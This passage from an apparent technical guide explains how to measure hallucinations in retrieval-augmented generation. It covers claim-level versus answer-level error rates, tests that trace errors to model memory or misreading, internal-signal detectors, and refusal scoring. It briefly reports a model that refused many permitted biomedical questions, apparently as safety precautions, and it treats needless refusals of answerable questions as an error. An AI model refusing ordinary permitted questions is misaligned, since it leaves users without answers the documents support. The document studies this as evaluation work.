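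Evaluators should also read a sample of answers next to the extracted claims to check for omissions. Claimify, for example, drops a whole sentence when it can't resolve an ambiguity, even if the rest of the sentence is clear. Evaluators should count these dropped sentences separately, because the error rate won't include any errors in them.

### Claims that need two passages

Suppose the answer also says that the tower grew by six metres between 2019 and 2023. The 2019 guide gives 324 metres and the 2023 web page gives 330, so the claim follows from the two passages together, but not from either one alone. A checker that reads one passage at a time would label it unsupported. RAGChecker would then count it as a hallucination, because the reference answer does not mention the growth either.

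Every unsupported claim is therefore worth checking again against all the passages together. If a claim now has support, the evaluator should record which passages are needed to support it. RAGChecker's distinction between relevant and irrelevant passages may not apply to such a claim, because the claim can depend on one of each.

As with sufficient context, the second check must not rely on connections that the passages don't establish. If one passage says that Eiffel's company built the tower and another says that "the company" went bankrupt, the claim that Eiffel's company went bankrupt is supported only if both passages refer to the same company.

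### What an unsupported error can be

Ru and colleagues describe unsupported errors as generated by the model itself, and say that a correct claim without support can only come from the model's own knowledge. But a misreading of the passages is also labelled unsupported, just like an error from memory. In the example, "building it took five months" is probably a misreading of the history page, which gives that time for the foundations. The claim about the tallest structure resembles nothing in the passages, so memory is a more plausible source.

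The human labels in *RAGTruth* help narrow down the possibilities. Annotators marked the exact words in each response that the source text did not support, and sorted them into four types:

| Type | Source text | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of about 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | A team airlifted them |
| Subtle conflict | The law bars trademarks that are "disparaging" | The law bars trademarks that are "disqualified" |
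| Evident baseless information | A restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | A bar has an "amazing happy hour" | The happy hour is daily from 4 to 7 pm |

A conflict contradicts or distorts the text, while baseless information adds to it. The evident types are easy to verify, and the subtle ones need more interpretation. The line between evident and subtle is not very sharp, since exact opening hours seem as clear an addition to the text as a delivery service.

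A conflict suggests that the model misread the passage, because the passage contained the right information. Baseless information suggests that the model relied on memory or guessed. Neither proves where the error came from. An answer of 1890 that comes from memory also conflicts with a passage that gives 1889, and a model can produce a baseless detail by inferring too much from a passage.

Two annotators labelled each response. They agreed 91.8 percent of the time on whether a response contained a hallucination, but only 78.8 percent on exactly which words were hallucinated. The labels are therefore more reliable for counting responses that contain hallucinations than for counting individual hallucinations.

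*RAGTruth* does not label errors copied from a source passage, so it contains no measure of grounded errors. Its annotators did tag unsupported details that might be true. This tag applies to 13.5 percent of all marked spans and to 29 percent of those in question answering (846 of 2,927). Treating every marked span as false will overestimate the number of unsupported errors.

### Counting claims or answers

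Results on *RAGTruth* also depend on whether one counts answers or errors. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counted an answer as hallucinated if it had any marked text. By this rule, 29.6 percent of 5,767 answers were hallucinated, ranging from 4.4 percent for GPT-4 to 51.2 percent for Llama-2-7B. In the full question-answering set, Llama-2-7B had about 11 times as many hallucinated answers as GPT-4 but 20 times as many marked errors, because its hallucinated answers contained two errors on average.

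A study of legal systems from August 2026 reports both kinds of rate. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli reanalysed the eight systems from their benchmark. These had answered 149 questions about the GDPR and 168 about Luxembourg's civil code, which is in French. The claim rates match the benchmark's RAGChecker hallucination figures, so they cover unsupported errors and leave out grounded ones. Five of the systems had these results on the GDPR:

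| System | Claims per answer | Claims that were unsupported errors | Answers with at least one | Answers with a contradicted claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 10.7% |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 14.7% |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 10.7% |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 5.3% |
| E5 + Llama3-8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 24.1% |

For BM25 with GPT-5, a vendor could advertise a rate of 1.5 percent and a critic could report 20.1 percent, both from the same labels. The gap is mostly due to the length of the answers. If each claim has a probability p of being an unsupported error, and the n claims in an answer are independent, then

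probability of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.015 and n = 17.9, this gives 24 percent. The observed rate is a little lower because errors cluster. Of the 149 answers, 119 had no unsupported errors, 15 had one and 15 had more than one.

The ranking of systems also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per answer. BM25 with GPT-4 had a lower claim rate than E5 with Mixtral (2.9 against 4.7 percent) but a higher answer rate (30.9 against 21.5 percent), because its answers were more than twice as long. The answer rate is more useful to a lawyer who may rely on any sentence in an answer. The claim rate measures how much of the text is faulty, but a system can lower it by adding safe, trivial statements. Evaluators should publish both rates, along with the average number of claims per answer.

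They should also explain how they averaged the error rates. The 1.5 percent is the mean of the rates for individual answers, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Pooling all the claims gives long answers more weight and produces about 51 errors in 2,670 claims, or 1.9 percent.

### Unsupported or contradicted

The last column of the table uses a stricter definition, which counts only contradicted claims. Under it, the rate for E5 with GPT-5 fell from 36.2 to 5.3 percent of answers, and the system went from second worst of the eight to best. Das and colleagues take the large drop to mean that most of the system's unsupported claims went beyond the evidence without contradicting it.

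The stricter figures need caution, though. On the civil code, BM25 with GPT-5 had unsupported errors in 8.3 percent of answers and contradicted claims, the stricter measure, in 16.6 percent. The strict rate could not be higher if every contradicted claim were also unsupported, so the two counts must be based on different comparisons. One possible explanation is that a claim can contradict one text but be supported by a retrieved passage, so only the strict count includes it.

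The automatic checker was also poor at recognizing contradictions. A legal expert found 7 contradictions among the benchmark's 453 GDPR claims. The published precision and recall imply that the checker flagged about 38 claims as contradictions and was right about only one of them. A person should therefore confirm contradictions before anyone reports them as a separate rate.

The choice of questions also had a large effect. GPT-4 had generated the benchmark's questions, so Das and colleagues repeated the test on 142 questions written by a legal expert. They found similar overall trends, but for BM25 with GPT-5 on the civil code, the share of answers with an unsupported error rose from 8.3 to 33.8 percent. That system had the lowest rate of all eight in the original test but tied for the second highest of the six retested.

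## Testing whether an answer came from the model's memory

Comparing an answer with the retrieved passages can show that a claim lacks support, but not whether it came from memory, a misreading, an inference or a guess. To find out, an evaluator has to run a further test. The easiest is to ask the same question without the documents and see whether the answer changes. Editing a fact in a passage and checking the answer again takes more work. Reading signals from inside the model takes the most, because it usually requires access to the model's weights.

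All these tests assume that the model makes the claim reliably. Most systems choose words partly at random, so the evaluator should first run the original prompt, passages included, about ten times. If the claim appears in only one run, its absence from a later test means little.

### Asking the question without documents

In the Eiffel Tower example, no passage gives an opening year and the model answers 1890. The evaluator can remove the passages and ask again. If the model still answers 1890, its memory alone is enough to produce the error. If it now answers 1889, memory is a less likely source, and the evaluator should check the passages for something that could have caused the error.

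For a long answer, each unsupported claim needs its own question. To test the claim that the tower was the world's tallest structure until 1950, the evaluator can ask when it lost that title. The question shouldn't mention 1950, because including a date may bias the model's answer toward it.

One match may be luck, so the question is worth repeating about ten times. A match is stronger evidence when there are many plausible answers, since two guesses at a year rarely agree but two guesses on a yes-or-no question agree half the time. The prompt should also ask for a best guess, because some models decline most factual questions when they have no documents, and a refusal doesn't show that the model has no answer in memory.

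In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) asked three models about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier. The reference answer is "Serb". All three answered "Bosnian" when they had retrieved passages and could also use their general knowledge. Without passages, GPT-4o mini answered "Serb", Llama-3-8B gave no nationality, and only Gemini 2.0 Flash still answered "Bosnian". Memory could explain Gemini's error, but it poorly explains the other two. Elchafei and colleagues describe "Bosnian" as contradicting the retrieved evidence, so the other two models probably misread the passages.

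A match shows that the model could have produced the claim from memory, but not that it did so in the original run. Memory is still a possible source when the answers don't match, because a passage can trigger recall of something that the question alone does not bring up.

### Comparing three ways of answering

Elchafei and colleagues ran this comparison on a large scale. They split 1,500 medical questions and 3,000 questions from HotpotQA into about 35,000 smaller questions, which they call facets. Each model answered every facet in three modes. In strict mode it could use only the retrieved passages and had to reply "no answer" if they were not enough. In soft mode it could add its general knowledge, and in the third mode it had no passages. The pattern of results determined the label:

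| Label | Pattern | Medical facets | HotpotQA facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | Retrieval finds nothing relevant and strict mode gives no answer | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Overridden | Strict mode fails, but soft mode or the model alone succeeds | 28.4% | 42.3% |
| Misaligned | The passages are on topic but contradict or do not support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| Helpful | The model alone fails, but strict mode succeeds | 38.1% | 37.6% |
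| Robust | All three modes give the same correct answer | 19.0% | 13.6% |

They conclude that models ignore relevant evidence four to seven times as often as retrieval fails to find any. The three modes are a good design, but the labels don't fully support this conclusion, because "overridden" also covers cases where the passages didn't contain the answer.

Their worked example is one of these cases. The question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy, and the answer is Billy Vessels. In strict mode the model answered neither facet, while in the other two modes it named Vessels and confirmed his trophy. Both facets were labeled "overridden" because the retriever had found passages that closely resembled the questions. But an automatic check of whether those passages supported the answers gave scores of only 0.00 and 0.10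 on a scale from −1 to 1. If the passages did not contain the answer, giving no answer was correct in strict mode, and there was no evidence to override in soft mode.

The "failure" figures show the same problem. All three models received passages from the same retriever for the same facets, so a label for failed retrieval should apply about equally often to each. But it applied to 20.6 percent of the medical facets for Gemini, 0.2 percent for GPT-4o mini and 0.1 percent for Llama. The labels must therefore depend partly on how each model responded.

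The 28.4 and 42.3 percent roughly measure how often the model's memory supplies something that strict mode does not. They are not rates of false claims, because a facet counts as overridden only if soft mode or the model alone gets it right.

Anyone who reuses the three modes should first label whether each retrieved context is sufficient to answer the question. If the context is sufficient and the model fails in strict mode but succeeds without passages, it probably has trouble using the evidence. If the context is insufficient, a model that follows its instructions would be expected to produce the same pattern.

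Grading the answers for correctness is also better than relying on token F1. On complex medical questions, Gemini's F1 was 0.357 in soft mode, 0.340 without documents and only 0.176 in strict mode. A refusal scores close to zero on F1, so part of the low strict-mode score may come from refusals rather than wrong answers.

### Changing a fact in the passage

When a passage and the model's memory agree, removing the passage reveals little about which one the model used. An evaluator can instead make them disagree. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues automated this in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) by replacing every occurrence of the answer in a passage with another name, date or number. In one example, they changed a passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in World War I, the model still answered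 "Germany".

They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and counted how often it then gave the original answer, the substituted answer or something else. The memorization ratio is:

memorization ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

Suppose an evaluator edits the passages for 200 questions. The model gives the new fact in 120 answers, the old one in 50 and neither in 30. The ratio is 50 / (50 + 120), or 29 percent. It leaves out the 30 other answers, so the evaluator should publish all three counts. A model that gave the new fact 12 times, the old one 5 times and neither 183 times would also have a ratio of 29 percent, even though the edits had led it to give neither fact for over 90 percent of the questions.

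In the original study, models often gave an answer that was neither the original nor the substituted one. A model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It gave the original answer in up to 20 percent of cases, and a model trained on news questions did so in up to 75 percent. The ratio also rose with model size across versions of T5 from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. These models had been trained on similar questions, sometimes the same ones, and they gave the original answer most often on questions they had seen in training.

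*Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), by contrast, found that other models of that period answered from memory relatively rarely, but warned that this would not hold for models with much richer knowledge or for systems with worse retrieval. Neither study is a good guide to current systems, so evaluators need to measure their own.

*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can also mean the model never learned the original answer. Longpre and colleagues' filter doesn't rule this out, because the model could have taken the correct answer from the original passage. A better filter is to ask each question without documents and keep only the questions for which the model gives the original answer.

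This can change the result a great deal. Suppose the model knows the original answer to 80 of the 200 questions. Of these 80, it gives the original answer to 50, the new one to 25 and neither to 5. The ratio for questions with a real conflict is then 50 / 75, or 67 percent, instead of 29 percent.

### Choosing edits the model could believe

Random substitutions often produce absurd passages. In another of Longpre and colleagues' examples, the fashion designer Mary Quant replaces Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven. A model may be right to ignore such a passage.

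Human graders judged 84 percent of passages grammatical after a random substitution of the same type, compared with 98 percent of the original passages. When asked to mark the answer to the question, they chose the intended one in 82 percent of the edited passages and 91 percent of the originals. These figures overstate how believable the edited passages are, because a grammatical passage can still be implausible, such as one that describes a declaration of war on Taiwan in 1917.

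A useful control is to replace the answer with another name for the same thing, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Both names are correct answers, so any increase in other answers comes from the editing itself.

The edit also has to be consistent with the rest of the text. If the evaluator changes the tower's opening year to 1891 but another passage mentions that it opened for the 1889 World's Fair, a model can still get 1889 from the documents. Clues within the edited passage, such as a person's age on a certain date, can also reveal the original answer.

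More recent work uses more plausible falsehoods. In a 2026 test, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages to include subtle errors, such as wrong dates, people or places. They used the passages to test fact-checking methods, not to calculate a memorization ratio. Knowing whether these passages supported an answer barely helped predict whether the answer was true. Ahmed and colleagues collected outdated documents, which are more natural still because their contents were once correct.

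Whether a model should follow a false document depends on its job. If a company wants answers based only on its own documents, following the substituted fact is correct and a high memorization ratio is a problem. A general medical assistant that rejects a false passage may protect the patient. The ratio measures how much a model relies on its memory when the two sources conflict, not how good its answers are. An evaluator can include true updates among the edits, such as the tower's new height of 330 metres, to check whether the model rejects only what is false.

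### Using an edit to explain one error

The same method can trace a single claim. In the Eiffel Tower example, the model gives 1887, the year construction began, as the opening year. The evaluator changes the starting year in the passage to 1886 and leaves the rest alone. If the model now answers 1886, it has misread the passage by taking the starting year as the opening year. If it still answers 1887, the year probably comes from memory.

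Changing the document would help explain the error in the ultrasound example from *ReDeEP*, where the model gave the document's general range, weeks 20 to 32, as the range for the best pictures. If the evaluator changed the general range to weeks 18 to 30 and the answer changed with it, the error would be a misreading of the document. If the answer stayed at 20 to 32, the model's memory would be a more likely source.

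Evaluators can also edit passages to test claims that the passages support. When a passage gives 1889 and the model answers 1889, the evaluator can change the year in the passage to 1891 and ask again. An answer of 1891 shows that the model uses the passage for this question, while an answer of 1889 suggests that it relies on memory.

### Reading the model's internal signals

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which draw on earlier text, including the retrieved passages, and a feed-forward network, which appears to store much of what the model learned in training. Sun and colleagues' ReDeEP method uses both components to estimate whether an answer came from the passages or the model's memory.

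ReDeEP computes its context score from the 10 percent of passage tokens that an attention head weights most heavily. It averages the vectors that represent these tokens and measures how similar the average is to the vector of the token that the model is generating. A high score means that the output resembles the text that the head attended to.

For the stored-knowledge score, ReDeEP converts the model's internal state into word probabilities just before and just after a feed-forward network. The more the probabilities differ, the more that network has changed the prediction. The method then adds up the scores from selected heads and layers:

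hallucination score = α × stored-knowledge scores − β × context scores

Here α and β are positive weights fitted to labelled data. An answer gets a high score if the feed-forward networks contributed a lot and the passages contributed little.

In Llama-2-7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher average context scores in answers without hallucinations than in answers with them. Sun and colleagues measured detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen one without hallucinations, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On *RAGTruth*, ReDeEP reached 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the model and the version of the method.

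Two of their other findings make it harder to read these scores as evidence of memory. In 77.5 percent of the cases where Llama-2-7B hallucinated, its attention heads attended to the right part of the document. The model had found the relevant text but failed to use it properly, which fits a misreading as well as an error from memory. They also found that stored-knowledge scores were lower for truthful answers the model could give without documents than for hallucinated answers, so a high score doesn't simply mean that the model has the answer in memory.

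Sun and colleagues also tested how changing parts of the model affected the probability of answers without hallucinations. They scrambled the attention of selected heads and multiplied the output of selected feed-forward networks by ten. These changes affected the probability more than the same changes to neighbouring components did. This is good evidence that the selected components help the model produce faithful answers, but it doesn't identify the source of any particular error.

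### LUMINA and InterpDetect

ReDeEP has to select heads and layers separately for each model and dataset. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) avoids this selection by comparing the model's next-word probabilities when it is given the retrieved documents with those when it is given random ones. If the probabilities differ greatly, the model is relying on the retrieved documents. This is similar to the test without documents, but it measures small shifts in probability rather than checking whether the answer changes.

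To measure the use of stored knowledge, LUMINA tracks the model's most probable next word through the layers. If that word becomes the leading candidate only in the late layers, LUMINA treats this as a sign that the model has added more of its own knowledge. The hallucination score is the stored-knowledge signal minus the context signal, with both weighted equally.

Yeh and colleagues compared the two methods on *RAGTruth* and on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles:

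| Model | RAGTruth, ReDeEP | RAGTruth, LUMINA | HalluRAG, ReDeEP | HalluRAG, LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Mistral-7B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.99 |

The HalluRAG results are less impressive than they look. The published precision and recall imply that each of the three models had only 79 test answers, and that the numbers of hallucinated answers were 20, 12 and 10. The 0.99 for Mistral is therefore based on ten hallucinations. A simple measure of the model's uncertainty, which does not distinguish between documents and memory, also reached 0.91 for Llama-2-7B and 0.92 for Mistral.

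Yeh and colleagues criticise earlier work for never checking that its scores measure the use of documents and memory, so they tested four predictions. For example, the context score should be higher with retrieved documents than without, and the stored-knowledge score should be higher without them. All four predictions held for every model. This check is useful, but it does not show how often the scores identify the source of an individual claim. Each test also used more than 65,000 tokens, enough for even a small average difference to be statistically significant.

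LUMINA also assumes that the retrieved documents are correct and sufficient. When Yeh and colleagues had GPT-5 classify 50 false alarms, it attributed 24 percent to poor documents, which led the answering model to rely on its own knowledge or say it could not answer, and 32 percent to mistakes in the human labels. Of 50 missed hallucinations, 64 percent were in summaries, where one false detail had little effect on the average score because most of the text followed the source.

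Tan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InterpDetect*, took ReDeEP's two scores from a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and trained a classifier on them. The data consisted of 1,852 answers to questions about company finances, with labels from automatic detectors and language models. The classifier then looked for hallucinations in answers from Qwen3-0.6B itself and from the larger GPT-4.1 mini:

| Detector | F1, Qwen3-0.6B answers | F1, GPT-4.1 mini answers |
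|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | 74.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 84.4% | 76.9% |
| RAGAS, an evaluation tool using GPT-4.1 | 77.7% | 76.2% |

F1 here combines precision and recall for hallucinated answers and does not count shared words. On the GPT-4.1 mini answers, InterpDetect caught 94 percent of the hallucinations, but 37 percent of the answers it flagged were not hallucinated. This is a respectable result for such a small model, especially since Qwen3-0.6B reached only 44.8 percent when asked to judge the same answers directly.

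Companies rarely give outsiders access to the internal states of their best models, and using a stand-in model gets around this main practical obstacle. LUMINA also works when one model scores another's answers. But a stand-in can't reveal what the original model remembered. If GPT-4.1 mini learned a false revenue figure in training, Qwen3-0.6B may never have seen it, so Qwen3-0.6B's stored-knowledge score is weak evidence of where the error came from.

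The labels in these detection tests, including those in *RAGTruth*, don't record the source of an error either. A high AUROC shows that the internal scores correlate with missing support, but an evaluator can already detect missing support by comparing the answer with the passages. A better test of attribution would use errors whose source is known. For example, an evaluator could change a fact in a passage and check whether the internal scores separate answers that follow the edit from answers that keep the old fact.

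### Judging supported and unsupported claims differently

FRANQ, from Fadeeva and colleagues, has a different goal. It estimates whether a claim is true, using one method if the passages support it and another if they do not:

P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the passages support the claim that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1890. If the claim is 90 percent likely to be true when the passages support it and 20 percent likely when they don't, the overall probability that it is true is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 27 percent.

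For long answers, FRANQ uses AlignScore, a small model trained to compare claims with texts, to estimate whether the passages support each claim. To estimate whether a supported claim is true, it uses the probability that the answering model gave the claim's words with the passages in the prompt. For unsupported claims, it removes the passages and recalculates the probability of the same words, without generating a new answer. For short answers, it samples several responses and measures how much they disagree.

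The raw probabilities are tiny because each is the product of many word probabilities. In one example, the words of the claim that chestnuts take 10 to 30 days to ripen in late August and September had a probability of 0.0000027 with the passages and about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ without them. FRANQ uses labelled claims to convert these numbers into realistic probabilities that a claim is true, with separate conversions for supported and unsupported claims. For this claim, the results were 60 percent if the passages supported it and 13 percent if they didn't. AlignScore gave a 98 percent chance of support, so the final estimate was 59 percent. The claim was true.

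The long-answer test used 76 questions: 44 from *RAGTruth* and 32 technical ones written by GPT-4. Four small open models answered each question from three Wikipedia passages. A version of GPT-4o with web search labelled every claim by whether the passages supported it and whether it was true, and people rechecked the claims labelled false or unverifiable. For Llama 3B, the rechecking raised the accuracy of the labels from 78 to 91 percent.

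The evaluation used average precision to measure how well each method ranked false claims above true ones. About 6 percent of Llama 3B's claims were false, so a random ranking would have an average precision of about 0.06. FRANQ scored 0.140 and the best standard method scored 0.117. For Llama 8B, FRANQ's main version scored 0.081, while a simple measure of uncertainty scored 0.102. On short answers, FRANQ had the highest average precision for all four models, but its lead over the best competing method was only 0.002 to 0.022.

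FRANQ assumes that unsupported claims come from the model's memory. That was more reasonable in this test than it would be in an ordinary RAG system, because the prompt for long answers told the models to take half their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge. About 63 percent of Llama 3B's claims were unsupported, although 91 percent of its claims were true. The probability of a claim's words, computed without the passages, separated true unsupported claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.67. This was the best result of any method tested on those claims, but it was still weak.

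Comparing the two probabilities can also help trace a claim's source. The words about chestnuts were roughly 770 million times as probable with the passages as without them, so the passages influenced the model. If an unsupported claim shows a similar gap, something in the passages probably prompted it, and the model is more likely to have misread them. If the claim is about equally probable either way, it could have come from memory. The comparison is sensitive to wording, since a model may know a fact but be unlikely to phrase it in exactly that way.

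The probability with passages is much less useful by itself. Ansari and Agrahari (2026), in *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, inserted small false details into answers and tested whether models assigned the altered text a lower probability. With adequate passages they usually did, and the AUROC was 0.81 to 0.91. When the models received only the top-ranked passage and the unsupported answers were naturally occurring, the AUROC fell to 0.29 and 0.20 for two combinations of model and dataset, so those models usually assigned a higher probability to unsupported answers than to supported ones.

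In some of those answers, the model seems to have filled in from memory a fact that the passage lacked. Others were refusals that repeated unsupported names from the question. Adding a second passage brought the AUROC back to about 0.75 in both cases. The 0.20 comes from a sample with only seven supported answers, so its exact value is uncertain, but the reversal is clear. A model's confidence in a claim is therefore not evidence that the claim came from the documents.

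### Assigning a label

When the passages do not support a wrong claim, an evaluator can label its source by both asking the model the same question without the documents and editing the detail in the passages that most resembles the claim. These are the two tests that need no access to the model's internals.

| Answer without documents | Claim after the edit | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong claim in most runs | Unchanged, or no detail resembles it | Parametric error |
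| A different answer, a refusal or no consistent answer | Changes to match the edit | Misreading |
| The same wrong claim in most runs | Changes to match the edit | Undetermined, since both sources may have contributed |
| A different answer, a refusal or no consistent answer | Unchanged, or no detail resembles it | Undetermined, perhaps a guess or an inference |
| Any | Changes to something unrelated to the edit | Undetermined |

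The evaluator should first check that the claim doesn't repeat a mistake in the user's question. Internal scores or token probabilities, if available, can help the evaluator choose which claims to test first, but they are not reliable enough to decide a claim's label.

The ten-claim answer about the Eiffel Tower contained two unsupported errors. To test the claim that building took five months, the evaluator would change the history page to give seven months for the foundations. If the model then gives seven months as the building time, and does not give five without documents, the error is a misreading. Nothing in the passages resembles the other claim, that the tower was the tallest structure until 1950. If the model also gives 1950 in most runs without documents, the claim is a parametric error. A correct unsupported claim with the same test results as a parametric error is parametric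 leakage.

The cause of some errors will remain undetermined, and the evaluator should report these errors separately. Suppose the evaluator attributes three of the seven unsupported wrong answers in the 100-question run to memory and two to misreading, and can't determine the cause of the other two. Memory then accounts for between three and five of the seven, or 43 to 71 percent.

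## Scoring refusals

Claim labels cover only what a system asserts, so a plain refusal gets no label, whether or not refusing was correct. To score refusals, an evaluator needs a rule for recognising them and a way to count two mistakes: declining a question that the documents answer, and answering one that they don't.

### What counts as a refusal

Suppose a user asks how many people visited the Eiffel Tower in 1905, and the documents give a figure only for 1900. A workable rule is to call a response a refusal if the reader comes away without an answer because the evidence is missing:

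| Response | Label |
|---|---|
| "The documents give a figure for 1900 but not for 1905." | Refusal |
| "I'm not certain, but probably about 200,000." | Answer, with a hedge |
| "The documents do not give the figure. About 200,000 people visited that year." | Answer |
| "Do you mean paying visitors only?" | Request for clarification |
| "I can't help with that request." | Refusal for some other reason |
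| An empty response or an error message | Technical failure |

In HopRefusalBench, their set of flawed multi-step questions, Xie and colleagues counted a response as a hallucination if it expressed doubt but still answered the question as if it were sound. Other researchers are more lenient. Kim and colleagues would not call a hedged error a hallucination, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list hedging as one way for a model to signal uncertainty. An evaluator who labels hedged answers separately can calculate the rates both ways.

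As in the coverage record, a question with two parts needs two labels. If the documents give the tower's opening date but not its cost, a response that gives the correct date and invents a cost gets one label for a correct answer and one for a missed refusal. Asking for clarification is correct if the question was underspecified, but otherwise it withholds an answer that the documents contain.

Some refusals are unrelated to missing evidence. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) compares four models on medical and biological questions. On the benchmarks where Claude Fable 5 often refused, it ranked last when refusals counted as wrong and first when they were excluded. On PubMedQA, it was right on 81.3 percent of the questions it answered, while the other models, which rarely refused, scored 71.7 to 76.6 percent. The refusals were probably safety precautions,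 so an evaluator who counted them as admissions of missing evidence would learn little about how the model handles gaps in its documents.

Technical failures can also distort the results, because a model that often gets stuck will look cautious if every run without an answer counts as a refusal. In HopRefusalBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro used up its eight searches without giving a final response on 47.0 percent of the questions, and it correctly refused 17.0 percent. Xie and colleagues counted the two separately.

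### Detecting refusals automatically

The simplest refusal detector searches each response for phrases such as "I don't know" or "cannot answer". It would miss "The provided excerpt does not contain the opening year", which uses none of them. It would also flag "I cannot answer for the later repairs, but the tower opened in 1889", even though it gives an answer. Adding "does not contain" to the list would catch the missed refusal, but it would also flag an ordinary answer such as "The original frame does not contain steel".

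In *FATHOMS-RAG*, Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues (2025) tested RAG systems on 93 questions about scientific papers. Their detector labelled each response a "statement" or an "abstention" by turning it into a vector and copying the label of the most similar labelled example. This method is more flexible than a phrase list, but it still labelled responses with the words "the provided excerpt does not contain" as statements. Any statement without the full reference answer counted as a hallucination, so proper refusals were scored as hallucinations. This happened twice among the 18 answers that a reviewer checked from one group of systems. Hildebrand and colleagues have since added examples to the detector's training data.

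A detector that overlooks even a few refusals can distort the score. If a system correctly refuses 35 of 50 unanswerable questions and the detector overlooks five of those refusals, the measured share of questions the system failed to refuse rises from 30 to 40 percent.

A language model handles varied wording better, but it also needs testing. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, a small model sorts responses into attempts and refusals before other models grade the attempts. In a trial on 107 difficult questions, this classifier failed without warning, and the backup rule would have scored every refusal as a wrong answer. The researchers found the fault before the main run. Evaluators should test their detector on refusals from every system being evaluated, since each tends to have its own stock wording, and then read a sample of responses under each label.

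Another solution is to tell the system to output a fixed code when it declines. This makes refusals easy to detect, but it also presents declining as an option, so the system may behave differently than it would without the instruction.

### False refusals and missed refusals

Suppose a test has 100 questions that the documents answer and 50 that they do not:

| | True answer | False answer | Refusal |
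|---|---|---|---|
| 100 answerable questions | 82 | 8 | 10 |
| 50 unanswerable questions | 9 | 6 | 35 |

All 15 answers to the unanswerable questions are missed refusals, including the nine true ones. The standard measures are:

false refusal rate = refused answerable questions / all answerable questions = 10/100 = 10%

missed refusal rate = answered unanswerable questions / all unanswerable questions = 15/50 = 30%

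refusal precision = correct refusals / all refusals = 35/45 = 78%

refusal recall = correct refusals / all unanswerable questions = 35/50 = 70%

refusal F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.74

Recall and the missed refusal rate always add up to 100 percent. Precision is different because its denominator mixes refusals of both kinds of question, which makes it depend on how many of each the evaluator included. F1 has the same problem. If the test had only 10 unanswerable questions and the system behaved in the same way, it would refuse 7 of them. Precision would fall to 7/17, or 41 percent, and F1 to 0.52, although the system had not changed:

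| System | False refusal rate | Missed refusal rate | F1 with 50 unanswerable questions | F1 with 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 10% | 30% | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

A system that refuses every question is useless, but it scores 0.50 on the original test, about the same as the example system scores on the smaller test. With 200 unanswerable questions, both systems would score 0.80.

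F1 also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake. Another system that wrongly refuses 22 of the 100 answerable questions and misses 8 of the 50 necessary refusals would also have an F1 of 0.74, but it would frustrate users with needless refusals twice as often and give about half as many answers that the documents cannot support. Evaluators therefore need to report both error rates, and F1 is informative only alongside those rates and the number of questions of each kind.

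*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests the two kinds of refusal error separately, in models given no documents. One task uses questions about facts from Wikipedia, which an ideal model would answer without refusing. Another uses questions about things that do not exist, which the model should decline to answer.

None of these measures depends on whether the answers are right. If all 82 correct answers in the example became wrong, both error rates and F1 would stay the same. An evaluation therefore also has to report the share of attempted answers that are wrong, which here is 8 of 90 for the answerable questions.

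### RefusalBench

The most detailed test of both mistakes dates from October 2025. Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, took questions that leading models could already answer and introduced a flaw into the question or its passages. Any new failure was then likely to come from the flaw. They used six kinds:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks how much "the bat" weighs, and the passages mention an animal and a baseball bat |
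| Contradiction | One sentence puts revenue at $10 million and another at $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who runs a company, but the passages describe only its products |
| False premise | The question asks why a company's Mars division failed, but it never had one |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for the average salary, and the passages give two salaries out of fifty |
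| Request for an opinion | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the passages give only their sizes |

Each kind came in three intensities. At low intensity, a careful reader can resolve the problem, so the model should answer. At medium intensity, the flaw is clear enough that the model should decline. At high intensity, the flaw is severe, often a logical paradox, and the model should also decline. For example, a low-intensity contradiction about the Eiffel Tower might pair "1889" with "the late 1880s", while a medium-intensity one might pair 1889 with 1887.

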